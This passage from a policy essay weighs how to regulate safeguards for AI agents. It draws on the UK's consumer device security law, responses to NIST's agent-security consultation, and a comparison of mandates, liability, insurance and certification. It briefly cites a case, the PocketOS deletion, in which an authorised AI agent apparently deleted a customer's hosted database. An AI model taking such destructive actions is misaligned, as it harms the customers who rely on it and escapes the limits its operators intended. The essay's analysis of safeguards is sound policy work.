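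The UK government considered a labelling scheme and rejected it. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *The UK PSTI Act Comes into Effect* says many manufacturers who answered the government's consultations preferred regulation to competing on security. This fits Akerlof's theory, in which a careful seller benefits when the law removes cheaper, weaker products.

The legislation was slow. Parliament received the bill in November 2021 and passed it in December 2022, but the duties only took effect on 29 April 2024, six years after the voluntary code. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and further daily penalties are possible.

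Default passwords now seem to be rare. *Am I Just Dumb?* (2026), a study of security advice for consumers, cites a survey of 270 devices that found documentation for 170, of which only eight (4.7%) had a documented default password. But the ban may not be the reason the figure is low, and devices without documentation may well be worse.

There is also little to compare it with. DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a UK government survey from the months before the law took effect, found that 17 of 33 manufacturers already met the password rule for all their products. But the researchers had approached 394 manufacturers, and some of those that declined were afraid of revealing that they didn't comply, so the 33 were probably more compliant than average.

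More years of data are available for judging the duty to publish a contact for security problems. Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT*, have checked the websites of popular manufacturers around the world every year since 2018. The share with a way to report a problem rose from 9.7% in 2018 to 27.1% in 2022 and 40.5% in 2025. The average rise was 4.4 percentage points a year in the first period and 4.5 in the second, so the UK law made no visible difference to the long-term trend.

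More specific measures suggest that the UK law did have an effect. It also requires manufacturers to state when they will respond to a report, which few companies would do unprompted. The share with both a policy and a timetable more than doubled in 2024, to about 21%, and reached 27.7% in 2025. Some of the new policies refer to the UK law by name.

Panesar and colleagues also checked the makers of popular devices at large retailers:

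| Retailers in | Manufacturers with a reporting policy, 2024 | Manufacturers with a reporting policy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 55 of 75 (73%) | 70 of 81 (86%) |
| Other European countries | 43 of 70 (61%) | 58 of 75 (77%) |
| United States | 29 of 64 (45%) | 35 of 45 (78%) |

The UK is nine points ahead, but chance could explain a gap of that size in samples this small. The American figure rose the most, although no such law applied there. That may be because global brands adopted one policy for every country, or because the researchers counted at most 15 manufacturers per retailer in 2025, after counting 29 at Walmart the year before. More than a year after the law took effect, 6 of the 15 manufacturers they checked at Amazon's UK store still had no policy, which suggests weak enforcement.

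The survey also found companies that had complied mainly on paper. Tefal's product manuals listed a dead web address for reporting problems. Life360, which makes tracking devices, had a contact file that had expired almost three years earlier. A regulator that only checked whether a policy existed might have passed both companies.

The costs came mostly from the paperwork. Manufacturers told DSIT's researchers that the security requirements were generally straightforward, except for stating how long they would provide updates. Of the 31 who described their preparations, 21 had taken legal advice or planned to. Many were unsure which products the law covered, for example whether it included devices that connect only through Bluetooth. Australia introduced similar rules on 4 March 2026, and the law firm MinterEllison reports in *Cyber security standards for consumer smart devices* that companies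 there also found compliance more work than they expected.

The precedent gives modest support to a narrow mandate. The password rule bans one bad default, which anyone can check for, and lets manufacturers decide how to replace it. A rule requiring hosts to offer a token that can't delete data would be similar. But the UK has not treated all software this way. The code that the government published for software vendors in May 2025, described in Slaughter and May's *Cyber update new software security code of practice*, is voluntary.

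### Responses to NIST

NIST received more than 80 substantive answers to its January 2026 request for advice on securing agents. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) summarises them for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. NIST planned only voluntary guidelines, so respondents had little reason to argue for a law, and their silence about one doesn't show that they oppose it.

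The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks instead of creating a new one for agents. Amazon, Microsoft and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology all took this view. Trade associations, including the Consumer Technology Association, BSA and TechNet, asked for guidance that is voluntary and doesn't prescribe particular methods. ACT, which represents app developers, warned that rules designed for the largest cloud companies could shut out small companies.

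Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum, Elastic and CrowdStrike went much further on the controls themselves, arguing that agents need at least one deterministic layer of enforcement outside the model. Elastic and CrowdStrike sell security software, so they could profit from such a requirement, but the technical argument is sound. The Forum, which represents large AI developers, also says in *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) that "significant gaps in guidance remain" on how agents should get access to tools. A legislature that wanted to regulate agents' access today would have to fill those gaps itself or wait for someone else to.

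Anthropic and Microsoft pointed out that the government's definitions of a security incident don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. For example, a law that required companies to report only unauthorised access might not have covered the PocketOS deletion.

Researchers and advocacy groups were generally more worried about waiting. In *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, a response from the Center for a New American Security, Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) predicted that without mature frameworks, companies would either be too cautious to adopt agents or press ahead until a serious breach forced a "disruptive correction". They also wrote that the right safeguards depend on the deployment and that "there is no universal configuration", which is an argument against a detailed mandate. Researchers at Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs agents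 that are 99.9% to 99.999% reliable, well above what today's agents achieve. Mallah (2026), in *NIST RFI Response*, welcomed the planned guidelines on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) proposed a technical system for overseeing running agents, intervening and reporting incidents.

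Criticism of the voluntary approach has continued. On 3 December, Parnes (2026) argued in the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed.

Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that whether standards are voluntary or mandatory matters as much as the trade associations think. If courts, government buyers and insurers all adopt a NIST standard, a small company might have to follow it without the exemptions and transition periods that a law might include. For now, they don't expect large companies to write the rules for their own benefit, because too many kinds of firm are involved. They worry more that NIST will choose one company's technical design, especially for agent identity, and give that company a lasting advantage.

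### The options compared

A mandatory baseline is one of at least six ways to get better safeguards:

| Option | Speed | Cost to small firms | Ease of checking | Who pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory baseline | Slow (29 months in the UK from bill to duty) | Low for a narrow rule, higher if it demands paperwork | Easy for tokens and undo periods, hard for a model's behaviour | The victim, unless the law adds compensation |
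| Compulsory disclosure | Slow, since it also needs a law | Low for facts the firm already knows | Easy to see that a statement exists, harder to see that it is true | The victim |
| Liability | Slow, since the first cases take years | Low until a claim, which could ruin the firm | A court checks after an accident | The company held liable |
| Insurance | Fast, since insurers can change terms at each renewal | A yearly premium | The insurer decides what to check | The insurer, up to the policy's limit |
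| Government purchasing | Fast once an agency adopts the terms | High for small suppliers, none for other firms | The agency can demand tests | The supplier may compensate the government, but not other victims |
| Voluntary certification | Fast | A fee for firms that choose to apply | Depends on the assessor | The victim |

One compromise would be to make every host publish which of its tokens can delete data and how long customers have to undo a deletion. Buyers could then tell the products in the example apart, but disclosure wouldn't give them a reason to care about losses to other people. Disclosure can also be harder than it sounds. In DSIT's survey, only 9 of 33 manufacturers had published how long they would supply updates for all their products, about half as many as met the password rule.

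Liability deals directly with losses to others, and it doesn't require a legislature to choose the right safeguard in advance. Anderson and Moore compare American and British banks. American banks generally had to refund a disputed card payment unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually refuse refunds by insisting that their systems were secure and the customer was mistaken. The British banks spent more on security and still suffered more fraud, perhaps because their staff had grown careless. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two countries differ in many ways, but it fits the idea that whoever pays for failures works harder to prevent them.

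Liability is hard to apply when several companies contributed to the loss. In the PocketOS case, a court would have to divide the blame among Anthropic, Anysphere, Railway and PocketOS itself. A small host that lost such a case might also be unable to pay the damages.

Insurance could help with that, but often many customers depend on the same host or model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $100,000. It expects to pay $1 million a year, and if the losses are independent, it will almost never pay more than about $2 million. If all 1,000 companies use one host and lose their data together, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying $100 million and otherwise pays nothing. Its expected payout is the same, but far fewer insurers could afford the bad year. Anderson adds that companies that know they cut corners may buy more insurance, which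 makes it expensive for careful ones.

Government purchasing rules can set standards without a new law that applies to everyone, but they have little direct influence on a hosting provider whose customers are mostly start-ups. Voluntary certification is the easiest option to start and has the worst record. Anderson and Moore report that some schemes have been so badly run that "approved" products were less secure than products picked at random.

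No option does well on every criterion, and different safeguards suit different options. A mandatory baseline suits controls that a server can enforce and a tester can check with one request. Liability is better suited to safeguards that depend on the model's judgement, because nobody can yet write down how careful an agent has to be.

### Which party a rule should bind

Anderson and Moore cite a long-standing view among legal theorists that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk. When a hosted database is deleted, that is usually the infrastructure provider, because its safeguards work no matter who sends the request. A law that applied only to companies that make AI would not cover the provider.

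Railway could fairly answer that it didn't choose PocketOS's agent or leave the token in a file. If hosts had to pay for every loss, agent vendors would have less reason to improve their products and customers less reason to protect their tokens, a problem economists call moral hazard. Anderson mentions that Volvo drivers have more accidents although the cars are known for safety, possibly because people who feel protected drive faster. A company might likewise give an agent more access if it knew the host had to restore whatever the agent deleted.

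Each party should be responsible for what it controls. The hosting provider would have to offer tokens that can't delete data and make deletions reversible for a set period. The agent vendor would have to ship its product with safe settings and describe its safeguards accurately. Customers would remain responsible for removing old tokens and keeping a backup elsewhere. They would also remain responsible for giving the agent a limited database login, because the hosting provider can't easily tell a mistaken DROP command from an intended one. The model developer usually doesn't know which database is live, so it would make little sense to require it to prevent deletions, but it could reasonably be required to publish how often its own safeguards fail.

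The UK's device law also divides duties, between manufacturers, importers and retailers, but each device has an identifiable manufacturer that can meet the main requirements alone. With agents, the provider's duty and the customer's depend on each other, because a limited token gives no protection if the customer also gives the agent an unlimited one.

A legislature could begin with the provider's two duties, much as the UK began with three of its 13 guidelines. It should avoid the UK's mistake of applying its device law to products already in shops, which manufacturers warned might force them to scrap unsold stock. Old tokens in customers' scripts pose a similar problem for hosts, so the law could require hosts to offer limited tokens from a fixed date and give existing unlimited ones another year before they expire.
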